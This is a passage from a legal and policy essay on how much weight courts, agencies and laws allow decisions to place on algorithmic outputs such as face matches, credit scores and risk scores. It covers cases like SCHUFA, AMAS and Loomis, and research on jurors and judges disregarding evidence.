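| Indirect questions | Queries that the defence has run on the system | A newer version may answer differently |
| Questioning during the investigation | Independent validation before use | The testers do not know what this defendant will dispute |
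| A chance to attack credibility | The software version, its known faults and the candidates it rejected | There is no motive to expose, and an expert is expensive |

The biggest improvement is in the row on indirect questions. An absent witness may refuse to answer written questions or answer them evasively, but the software processes every query. In the detective's case, the defence could ask for the search to be repeated with the man's photograph removed. If the next candidate scores almost as high, the match is much weaker evidence against him. The defence may be able to learn this from the list of rejected candidates, without a new search.

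Prior validation is the weakest substitute. It helps the judge assess accuracy but gives the accused no chance to answer. The Court values questioning during an investigation because the accused's own lawyer can raise the points that matter to the defence. A laboratory that tested the software on passport photographs two years earlier did not test how it handles images from a ceiling camera in bad light.

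Gless thinks the defence should be able to search a body of data with the same tool as the prosecution and refine its searches. The European Court of Human Rights has partly supported this idea. In Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland (2019), prosecutors had used software to sift a huge collection of bank documents, and the Court thought that the defence should in principle have been able to search the results for helpful evidence. It found no violation on this point, partly because the defendants had not asked a court to order access.

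National courts differ on how much access to data they give the defence. In a chapter of Lelieur's volume, Gless reports that Dutch courts let the defence propose search terms, which the prosecution then runs on the whole data set. They have also dismissed requests for the data and the search tool as "fishing expeditions" when the defence could not say what it hoped to find, though the defence can hardly be specific if it has never seen the tool or its data. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court was more generous in a 2020 speed-camera case, holding that a fair trial in principle includes access to stored measurement data even if they are not in the case file.

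In State v. Arteaga (2023), a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about a facial recognition search, including its error rates and the other candidates. The search had led to a suspect whom witnesses then picked out of photographs. The order gave the defence information it could use to argue about how much the match should count, but the court did not limit that weight itself.

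Source code seems less useful for challenging a face match than the AIDP resolutions suggest. Code can reveal an ordinary programming error, which may be what the defence needs when the evidence comes from accounting software like Horizon. But a system trained on millions of faces stores what it learned as numbers that no expert can simply read. A defendant with a limited budget would probably do better to pay for queries to the system than for a review of its code.

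### Outside criminal trials

Article 6(3)(d) protects only people charged with a criminal offence. The Court interprets "criminal" broadly enough to include some traffic fines, but not a refused loan or a rejected job application. If a dispute about a civil right reaches a court, Article 6(1) still requires a fair hearing in which neither side has a serious disadvantage, but it does not separately list a right to question witnesses.

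In Regner v. the Czech Republic (2017), an official lost his security clearance because of a secret document he never saw. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found no violation, largely because the Czech judges could read the document and decide for themselves whether it justified the decision. This reasoning works badly for an opaque AI score. A judge can form some view of an informant's report by reading it, but seeing a score does little to help the judge decide whether it is right.

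Many decisions also never reach a judge. Gless describes how the Dutch tax authorities built risk profiles to find fraud in childcare benefits and penalised families based on the system's indicators. No court compared the score with the other evidence beforehand, so the families had to contest the result afterwards. A job applicant may never learn that they were ranked. Data protection law gives some of these people a right to an explanation, but for most of them, being told about the output matters more than the distinction between important and decisive evidence.

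Unlike a criminal defendant, a benefit claimant usually has no lawyer or trial date, and cannot be expected to design queries for a fraud model. An agency that wants to rely on the model's scores should therefore have to arrange testing in advance and let each claimant correct the facts behind their score.

### The English presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 previously allowed a computer-produced document as evidence only if someone showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents. The Law Commission recommended repealing the section in 1997, having concluded, according to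 the Law Gazette, that it "serves no useful purpose". The presumption replaced it in 2000.

The defence only has to show that the software may not have worked correctly. The prosecution must then prove that it did. Mason, in *The presumption that computers are reliable*, describes this threshold as low in principle. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, calls the burden "unmanageable for the defendant", because even a software expert may struggle to explain an algorithm.

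Both descriptions can be true. Someone accused of stealing from a post office could say that the shortfall was a Horizon error, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of Horizon's faults. A low threshold does not help a defendant much if they cannot get the evidence needed to meet it. The presumption in *Keskin* spares the defence this difficulty when the evidence comes from a witness.

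When the Court of Appeal reviewed 42 of the Post Office convictions in 2021, it used something close to a test of decisiveness. It asked whether the reliability of Horizon's data had been essential to the prosecution and whether there was independent evidence that money was missing. It quashed 39 convictions and upheld the three in which Horizon had not been essential. Judges could sort real cases by how much they depended on Horizon's output, but they did so years after the defendants had been punished.

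The presumption has a further weakness for AI. Facial recognition software produces some false matches even when it works exactly as designed, so presuming that it worked correctly gives a court almost no information about whether a match is true. Bringing back section 69 would not solve this, since a prosecutor could show that the system was operating properly without mentioning its error rate. PROBabLE Futures considers both the old section and the presumption outdated for probabilistic output like this.

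The position in English civil courts is less clear. Mayer Brown writes that Parliament repealed the equivalent civil provision in 1995 and that no presumption ever replaced it. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, written by researchers for Bentham's Gaze, nevertheless treats the presumption as relevant to payment disputes, for example.

The government asked for views on reform between January and April 2025. The proposed reform would cover evidence that software generates, expressly including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records, such as photographs, phone extraction reports and breathalyser readings. The presumption would therefore still apply to the shop's camera footage, but might no longer apply to the face match made from it. According to the Law Gazette, the Ministry of Justice worried that making prosecutors prove that every device works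 would slow cases. That is a fair concern for breathalysers, which courts see constantly, but less so for a face match that identifies the only suspect.

The ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses. In *A framework to update the Common Law presumption* (December 2025), Thimbleby was still proposing how to change the rule, and argued that both digital technology and its developers need regulation. The Starmer government, which opened the consultation, left office in 2026, and it is unclear whether its successor will take up the reform.

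## Weight limits in laws on automated decisions

In the European Union, someone whose bank refuses them a loan has to rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR, because the European rule on untested evidence doesn't apply. Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it seemed that a bank could avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law and is separate from the human rights court in Strasbourg, ruled that having an employee make the final decision is not always enough to avoid the article.

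### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. It uses the past behavior of people with similar characteristics to predict whether a person will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries that she considered wrong.

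SCHUFA told OQ her score, which was 85.96% according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and described its method in broad terms. It would not say which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

*Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* (Noguera, 2024) reprints the judgment with a commentary. The Court of Justice divided Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court treated the calculation of the score, rather than the bank's refusal, as the decision. That made the second condition easy to meet, because nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically.

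The bank's conduct mattered only for the third condition. The Court of Justice held that a score significantly affects a person if the lender "draws strongly" on it or, in another paragraph, if it plays a "determining role" in granting credit. The score can therefore be an automated decision even if an employee considers the application carefully, because the test is how much the lender's answer depends on the score. According to Noguera, companies had previously assumed that a final human step kept them outside Article 22.

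The German text, which is the authentic one because a German court referred the case, uses *maßgeblich* for both "strongly" and "determining", although the English words sound like different degrees. The Strasbourg judges had found *maßgeblich* unclear in *Schatschaschwili*, since it can mean anything from "important" to "decisive".

The Court of Justice had little evidence of how strongly lenders relied on the score, and its judgment contains no lending figures. It took the word "strongly" from the question that the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden had sent it. It also relied on that court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. This is normal, since national courts establish the facts and the Court of Justice interprets the law.

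Even good figures of this kind would not quite prove that the score determined the refusals. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If most of those applicants also have low incomes and unpaid debts, the bank might have refused 90 of the 100 without seeing a score. To apply the removal test, someone would have to compare these applicants with similar people whose scores were acceptable. It is much safer to infer that the score was decisive for the lenders that Verfassungsblog describes, which automatically refuse anyone below a set score.

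The Court of Justice also wanted to close a gap in protection. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ this information, and the bank could not because it didn't have it.

A score can be lawful even when a lender relies on it strongly, because Article 22 of the GDPR has exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. The law therefore requires safeguards when reliance is strong, much as the European Court of Human Rights now does when untested evidence is decisive.

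Verfassungsblog welcomed the ruling but pointed out a practical difficulty. One bank may treat a score as its only criterion while another treats it as one factor among many, so the same score is a decision only at the first bank. The agency has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but it cannot know then how each customer will use the score. A possible solution is to treat every credit agency score as a decision, which would be far easier to apply because nobody would have to measure the score's weight. American law already requires agencies to disclose a person's score and the main factors that lowered it, whatever the lender does with it.

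### The Austrian job-seeker score

Two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's highest administrative court applied it to a system whose users had much more discretion than a bank clerk applying a cut-off score. The Austrian employment service (AMS) had developed a statistical model, AMAS, that estimated how likely a job seeker was to be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. Its inputs included age group, sex, education, health limitations, care duties, occupation, career history and the regional labour market.

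AMAS then placed each person in a group with high, medium or low prospects. The service planned to give the most support to the middle group. People in the low group would have kept access to 90–95% of support measures but lost the expensive specialised training. Counsellors were to discuss the result with each job seeker and make the final classification themselves.

AMAS was to become compulsory in January 2021. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned it, partly because it could not rule out that counsellors would sometimes rely on the score alone. That December the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban, reasoning that the service's guidelines left the final decision to the counsellors.

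The higher court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned this judgment. It pointed out that in the SCHUFA case the lender also made the final decision. Training and guidelines might show that a classification did not rest *solely* on AMAS, but they did not rule out that AMAS was *decisive*.

The judges could not say whether the use of AMAS amounted to an automated decision, because the lower court had not established which other factors counsellors took into account, to what extent, or how they were meant to use the score. They therefore sent the case back to the lower court. The answer mattered because the judges saw nothing in the employment service's governing statute that would authorise an automated decision of this kind.

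On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court decided that AMAS was not decisive. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* lists the facts the court relied on. Counsellors were trained to make their own assessments and always interviewed the job seeker first. They were allowed, and in some circumstances required, to depart from the score, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. Each regional office had someone who could check a doubtful result. The service also tracked corrections so it could step in if a counsellor routinely accepted scores.

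Nearly all of these facts concern what counsellors were allowed or told to do. The pilot had begun at the end of 2018, but the court's reported reasons include no figure for how often counsellors had changed a classification. The data protection authority had cited expert reports on automation bias, and the court answered that there were "no indications" that counsellors would treat AMAS as decisive despite the guidelines and monitoring.

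The employment service may have had no figures left to provide. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said that the 2020 ban had forced it to delete everything connected with AMAS and that it would not revive the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

The ruling reasonably answers whether the service had designed AMAS to leave room for independent judgement. It answers the higher court's question, how much the other factors counted, much less well. The GDPR also requires whoever controls the processing to demonstrate compliance, and a court that accepts a lack of signs to the contrary comes close to putting that burden on the regulator. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court did not permit an ordinary appeal, although the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

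A month before the ruling, NEGZ's German slide deck *Art. 22 DSGVO als Show-Stopper für KI in der Verwaltung* (2025) presented Article 22 as a show-stopper for AI in public administration. If other courts follow the Austrian reasoning, Article 22 is unlikely to stop an agency with careful guidelines and a correction button from using AI.

### Proof of a particular decision

In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof considered the case of a man who had asked a credit agency to explain how it calculated his score. A mail-order company had looked up the score in April 2019, two years before he asked. The lower court found that a bad score could lead the retailer's system to automatically refuse payment by invoice or in instalments. It held that the agency owed him the explanation because scores were a deciding factor in how retailers dealt with customers.

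The higher court annulled this judgment because the lower court had not established that somebody had made a concrete decision about this man, that the score had decisively influenced it, and that it had affected him significantly. The possibility that this had happened was not enough, nor was a general finding about how retailers use scores. The judges described this as settled case law.

Their reading fits the text, since the right concerns information about a decision. But a customer like him, who never sees the invoice option at the online checkout, may not realise that anyone has made a decision, and the retailer and the agency hold the records that would show it. Austrian customers have no presumption like the one in *Keskin*, so a limit on decisive reliance protects them only if they can first find out about the decision.

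### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would replace people's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. An automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was moving away from the general ban.

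The change would have kept the word "solely" and left open how strongly a lender may rely on a score. Member state governments seem less keen on the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, reported that an early compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, appeared to drop the new structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reported that the Council agreed its position on the whole package in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations with the other EU institutions would follow. Article 22 keeps its present wording until those negotiations end.

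### State v. Loomis

Seven years before SCHUFA, judges in Wisconsin had to decide how much weight a risk score may carry in sentencing. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales.

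The sentencing judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision, and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that the use of a COMPAS risk score at his sentencing denied him due process, partly because the company that made COMPAS would not reveal how it worked. In *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal but restricted the use of the scores. Judges may consider them along with other factors, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether someone can be supervised safely and effectively outside prison.

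The justices accepted that the sentencing judge had stayed within these limits, because the judge had explained that other independent factors supported the result. At a later hearing, the judge also said that the scores only corroborated the other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without them. The judge was applying the removal test to their own reasoning, which Loomis was challenging. The judge may well have been right, since many judges would have imprisoned a man with Loomis's record, but a judge influenced by the scores could sincerely have said the same thing.

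A defendant in Wisconsin who claims that a judge relied on an improper factor also has the heavy burden of proving it by clear and convincing evidence. The defendant can rarely produce more than the hearing transcript and whatever the judge says afterwards.

The "independent" factors were not fully independent of the COMPAS score. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, according to its guide for practitioners. Loomis's report listed at least five returns to custody while on parole, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and twelve earlier arrests. The judge separately cited Loomis's history under supervision, which covered some of the same facts. That history is good evidence with or without a score, but a judge who adds the score to it counts part of the history twice.

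The justices also required sentencing reports with COMPAS scores to carry written warnings that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin, that some studies had raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring. The justices expected the warnings to help judges decide "the appropriate weight" to give the scores.

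A comment in the Harvard Law Review, also titled *State v. Loomis*, argues that encouraging scepticism does little to tell judges how much to discount a score. A judge who sees an 8 out of 10 and reads every warning could comply by treating it as a 7 or by ignoring it. The warnings mention "questions" about minority offenders but not how serious they are. One analysis had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. The company disputed that analysis, and the warnings include neither side's figures.

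The comment adds that people find it hard to move away from a number once they have seen it, which psychologists call anchoring. Most judges also cannot assess a secret method themselves. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". She agreed with the result, but wanted sentencing judges to record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant. The comment favors excluding secret tools, or restricting them until there are more studies. Exclusion, like Gless's remedy for AI evidence, removes the need to specify how much a score may count.

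According to the Wisconsin opinion, the state's corrections department predicts that its staff will disagree with a risk score in about 10% of cases, and encourages them to override the score when they do. An auditor could use that figure as a benchmark for the department's staff, but there is no such benchmark for judges.

### The EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's 2024 AI Act has prohibited AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics, whether a person will commit a crime. The word "solely" limits what the prediction may be based on, not how much weight an officer may give it. A system that also uses objective facts linked to a crime may therefore fall outside the prohibition, however closely the police follow its predictions.

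Article 26(10) covers searches like the detective's, in which police run recorded images through facial identification software after the event. Police may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person. They need other evidence if courts read this rule like Washington's statute, but only need an officer to consider the match properly if courts read it as most lawyers read Article 22 before SCHUFA.

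The stricter reading makes better sense of the Act as a whole, because Article 14(5) already bars anyone from acting on an identification by such a system unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If a human check were also enough to satisfy Article 26(10), that article would usually add nothing. This argument is not conclusive, because EU or national law can exempt the police from the two-person rule as disproportionate, and Article 26(10) would then be useful even on the weaker reading.

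Two-person verification doesn't limit how much weight a decision may place on a match. The two checkers may catch a bad match when the faces look quite different, but an innocent look-alike can mislead them both, as he can mislead a witness at a line-up. The stricter reading of Article 26(10), however, might let the police rely on the matched man's dark jacket.

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the two-person rule and Article 26(10), were originally due to apply from August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the EU adopted an amending regulation on 29 June 2026, which entered into force on 27 July. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the negotiators had agreed to change the timetable and some of the high-risk obligations. The Commission had proposed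 that the requirements start applying to systems of this kind by December 2027 at the latest, so European police probably do not have to follow either rule yet.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new wording, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act allows most solely automated decisions, as long as people can learn about them, respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The main remaining restriction is on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

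The British clause on profiling gives weight a small role, since a bank that relies almost entirely on a credit score will find it harder to argue that its employee's involvement was meaningful. But Parliament did not say how much reliance is too much, and left ministers to add detail by regulation. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit. A loan officer who reads and considers the whole file but follows the score every time probably satisfies the British test, though in Germany the score might still fall under Article 22.

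### Colorado and California

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covers systems that make, or are a "substantial factor" in making, consequential decisions about matters such as someone's job, loan, housing or insurance. The Act defines "substantial factor" more broadly than it sounds, to include any AI output that assists in making the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. Almost any useful evidence would meet this test, even a face match from a very blurred image.

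Such a low threshold would be unworkable for a ban. In Colorado it triggers other duties, such as assessing the system's risks, telling people about its use and offering an appeal against a bad result, so a broad definition does less harm. Legislators have since reopened the law, and in 2025 they postponed its start to June 2026, so the original text is more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to Colorado companies' current duties.

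Colorado's 2023 privacy rules distinguish between processing that is solely automated, processing that a human merely reviews, and processing in which a human is involved. To count as involved, a person must give meaningful consideration to the data or the output and have the authority to change the result. The middle category allows for the possibility that someone looks at an output without contributing much.

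A 2024 draft of rules from California's privacy agency would have covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision. The final regulations of 2025 dropped this test of weight and cover only technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, a phrase similar to one in New York City's hiring law. In California's rules, this means that a business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, the person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply.

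These conditions are fairly concrete, and a business can document all three, but they don't restrict what the person concludes. The regulations therefore don't cover a recruiter who understands a software ranking, reads every application and then always hires the top-ranked candidate. *When is a decision automated?* similarly argues that the definitions in European law fail to capture the many systems that assist human decision-makers without replacing them.

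California's No Robo Bosses Act, a bill the legislature passed in 2025, came closer to a weight limit. It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relied primarily on such a system, a human reviewer would have had to look at other relevant information as well. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October.

### Health insurers

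Several American states have restricted AI in health insurance by requiring a medical professional to make the decision. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI to review whether a treatment is medically necessary. But only a physician or another competent professional may deny, delay or change care on that ground, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The software also may not base its determination solely on data about groups of patients.

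Arizona's rule, due to start in July 2026, is worded more like a weight limit. A medical director must personally review each denial, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The rule therefore covers a colleague's recommendation as well as a computer's.

Texas used the strictest wording. Since September 2025, its law has forbidden the companies and staff who review treatments from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". How much this restricts them depends on what "make" means. If software partly makes the determination when a doctor follows its recommendation to refuse treatment, it may carry no weight in a denial. If the law covers only denials that the software itself issues, the doctor may follow every recommendation.

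Requiring a doctor to make the decision protects patients only if the doctor looks at the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim in a batch that software had marked for denial. Cigna disputed the account. Those doctors were licensed and had signed the denials, so they would have satisfied a rule that only specified who must make the decision. California's additional duty to consider the patient's own history is more useful, because an inspector can ask whether the doctor opened the medical record.

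### The phrases compared

Many of these rules do not specify who has the burden of proof. For those rules, the third column lists the party that would probably have to produce the facts.

| Rule | Key phrase | Who has to show what | From which facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | The lender "draws strongly" on the score | A national court establishes the reliance; the agency then needs one of the exceptions | Refusal in almost all cases of low scores |
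| Austria, AMAS | The score is decisive for the classification | The employment service, in principle, that it was not | Training, interviews, power to correct and monitoring |
| Austria, June 2026 | The score decisively influenced a concrete decision | In practice, the person has to point to the decision | A particular refusal and its effects |
| Wisconsin, *Loomis* | "The determinative factor" | The defendant, by clear and convincing evidence, that the judge relied on the score improperly | The transcript and the judge's later explanation |
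| AI Act, Article 5(1)(d) | "Based solely on" profiling or personality traits | The supplier or user, that the system also uses relevant facts | The system's inputs |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | "Separately verified and confirmed" | The user of the system, that two competent people checked | Records of both checks |
| AI Act, Article 26(10) | "Based solely on the output" | The police, that something else supported the decision | Other evidence in the file or, on the weaker reading, an officer's review |
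| UK, 2025 Act | "No meaningful human involvement" | The organisation, that a person contributed | The person's role and the extent of profiling |
| Colorado, 2024 Act | "Substantial factor" | The state attorney general, that the law covers the system | Whether the output could alter the outcome |
| California privacy rules | "Substantially replace" | The business, that a person was involved | The reviewer's knowledge, analysis and authority |
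| California health insurance | Only a professional may deny care | The insurer, that a professional considered the individual patient | The medical record and the reviewer's notes |
| Arizona health insurance | Not "solely" on others' recommendations | The insurer, that the medical director used independent judgement | The director's own review |
| Texas health insurance | Not "wholly or partly" by an automated system | The insurer, that the software did not make the denial | What the software produced and what the doctor did with it |

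## Experiments on following instructions to discount advice

The written warnings that accompany COMPAS scores in Wisconsin can help only if judges can deliberately give less weight to a persuasive result after seeing it. Lord Phillips doubted that jurors could do this with hearsay. Psychologists have tested similar instructions since the 1950s, but in most of their experiments on jurors they told people to ignore an item completely rather than give it less weight.

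### Jurors who must ignore evidence

In a typical experiment, all the mock jurors follow the same trial, but some also learn something inadmissible, such as an old conviction, and hear the judge tell them to disregard it. If the instruction works perfectly, these jurors convict no more often than those who never learned the inadmissible information.

In *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (2006), Steblay, Hosch and colleagues combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and the judge's instruction to disregard it did not fully remove the effect. Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes their description of the remaining effect as small but "quite robust".

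Jurors may comply better if the judge gives a reason, and the kind of reason matters. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes an experiment in which some mock jurors learned that a wiretap was inadmissible because it was illegal, and others because it was unreliable. Those who learned it was unreliable convicted less often. Jurors can apparently discount evidence to some extent, but are less willing to if they think it is probably true.

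This is fairly encouraging for limits on face matches, because a police force can truthfully tell its detectives that matches are sometimes wrong. It is less encouraging for the European rule's other purpose of giving the accused a chance to answer the evidence, because that applies even when the evidence is accurate.

An instruction can also backfire. In the 1950s, researchers at the University of Chicago found that mock jurors awarded more money when the judge told them to disregard the defendant's insurance than when they heard about the insurance without any objection. Psychologists' two main explanations are that trying to suppress a thought can make it more prominent, especially when someone is busy following a complicated trial, and that people resent restrictions on what they may consider.

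A Michigan appeal court relied on this danger in the case of John Antonio Poole. His lawyer had not objected to a hearsay statement that Poole's uncle made while negotiating over his own charges. The court excused this because it reasoned that an instruction to disregard the statement would probably have drawn the jury's attention to it. American appeal courts nevertheless often uphold convictions on the assumption that such instructions work.

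Sandberg and colleagues looked for ways to make the instruction more effective. They tested four additions:

- making jurors suspicious of why the other side had introduced the evidence
- giving a substantive reason for ignoring it
- asking jurors to commit to disregarding such evidence
- asking them to advise future jurors on how to do so

The four worked best together. In a second experiment with a hypothetical murder trial, jurors who received all four convicted less often than jurors who received only the standard instruction.

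The package's exact effect is unclear because the second experiment had no group that received it after hearing only admissible evidence. The package may have reduced the weight jurors gave the forbidden item, or it may have made them more sceptical of the prosecution in general. A judge also could not deliver all of it, because a judge who questions one side's motives no longer appears impartial.

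Research on confessions separates these two possibilities better, because jurors should discount some confessions and not others. *The effect of confession evidence on jurors' verdict decisions* (2024) combined data from 24,860 participants across 83 samples. Compared with no confession, an uncoerced confession increased convictions by 0.70 standard deviations (Hedges' g), and one coerced by police increased them by 0.34. Jurors therefore discounted coerced confessions by roughly half.

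Instructions from the judge reduced convictions only when the confession was coerced, which is what a good instruction should do. Expert testimony reduced convictions whether or not the confession was coerced, so it also weakened the prosecution's better confessions. Jurors in these experiments could look for signs of coercion in the facts of the case, but a detective has no comparable sign that a face match is false.

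### Judges who must ignore evidence

In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski gave short written cases to 265 sitting American judges at five training conferences. For each case, they compared judges who never saw the inadmissible information with judges who saw it and had to ignore it. In several cases, the judges who saw it had ruled it inadmissible themselves.

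| Information to ignore | Judges who never saw it | Judges who had to ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| An injured man's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average award of $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| The same man's demand for $10 million | Average award of $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| A plaintiff's admission to his own lawyer that undermined his claim | 56% ruled for him | 29% |
| The sexual history of an alleged rape victim | 49% convicted | 20% |
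| An injured plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average award of $778,000 | $685,000 |
| A drug offender's admissions under a cooperation agreement | 78 months in prison | 86 months on average |
| The drugs and gun that a search uncovered | 24% found probable cause | 28% |
| A confession after police refused to call a lawyer | 18% convicted | 21% |

The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance, and the difference for the fraud convictions is statistically borderline. The awards also varied widely, so the averages overstate the effect on a typical award. The low demand reduced the median award only from $600,000 to $500,000, and the high demand raised it from $700,000 to $1 million.

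Ruling the information inadmissible sometimes made little difference. Of the judges who excluded the recording of the plaintiff talking to his lawyer, 29% ruled for him, compared with 25% of those who admitted it. But only 12 judges admitted it, and they may have seen the case differently from the start.

The drug sentencing case most closely resembles a weight limit. The defendant had told prosecutors that he helped his cousin make methamphetamine and that the cousin's 15-year-old girlfriend often tried it. Prosecutors had promised not to use this against him but asked anyway for a higher sentencing range, which would have raised the minimum sentence by 73 months. Thirteen of the 15 judges refused the request but still gave him about eight months more than judges who did not know about the girl.

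This result is largely due to the sentencing guidelines. Judges who refused the request had a range of 78 to 97 months, so a judge who was angry about the girl could not change the sentence much without departing from the guidelines. The range limited the effect of the information without requiring anyone to forget it. A weight limit may likewise work better by restricting what an official can do after seeing an output than by requiring the official to believe the output less.

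The search case matters because it concerns probable cause, the standard that the Washington and Maryland limits use. A police officer had searched a car after smelling what he thought was burnt methamphetamine. Judges who knew that he had found ten pounds of the drug and a murder weapon were hardly more likely to approve the search than judges who had to decide before the search. The researchers suggest that judges may have a rule of thumb that a vague claim about a smell is not enough. They also note that the search and confession rulings were more likely than the others to face serious review on appeal.

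If either explanation is right, judges would find it easier to obey a limit when they have a simple rule to apply or a higher court checks the result. Wistrich and colleagues tested neither explanation. Their search comparison included 93 judges, which gave them only about a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points.

Legal experience does not always help people disregard irrelevant information. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compares its results with an earlier experiment in which 31 federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. A sympathetic but legally irrelevant description of the defendant influenced the judges. It did not influence students in the same experiment or GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that Posner and Saran tested on the same case. They did not test whether the model's advice would have helped the judges.

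Because judges often struggled to disregard inadmissible information, Wistrich and his co-authors recommend keeping it from whoever decides the case. One judge could handle settlement talks and another the trial. A police force could similarly have one detective run the face search and another assess the remaining evidence before seeing the result.

### Measuring the weight of advice

Experiments on advice can measure how far someone discounts it, even if they don't ignore it completely. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that their final estimate moves:

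weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a loan officer thinks an applicant has a 40% chance of defaulting. The bank's software puts it at 80%, and the officer settles on 70%. The officer has moved 30 of the 40 points between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.75. It would be 0 if the officer had stayed at 40% and 1 if the officer had moved to 80%.

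A bank could turn this into a weight limit. With a maximum of 0.5, the officer in this example could go no higher than 60%. But the officer would have to record the first estimate before seeing the software's. Otherwise the officer could see the 80%, write down 60% as an independent view, and finish at 70%, still within the limit. The officer might do this in good faith, not realizing how much the 80% had influenced the 60%.

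No published experiment seems to have included an instruction to keep the weight given to an AI output below a set level. Existing experiments vary how the output is presented, or what participants do before seeing it, and then measure how often participants follow it.

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can count how often people change their minds. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with advice from several AI systems, measured how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was correct and how often they kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. Both measures require people to answer before seeing the advice, because someone who agrees with the AI may have reached the same conclusion alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also uses the person's own prediction to calculate how good a decision could be if it made the best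 use of the information in both that prediction and the AI's.

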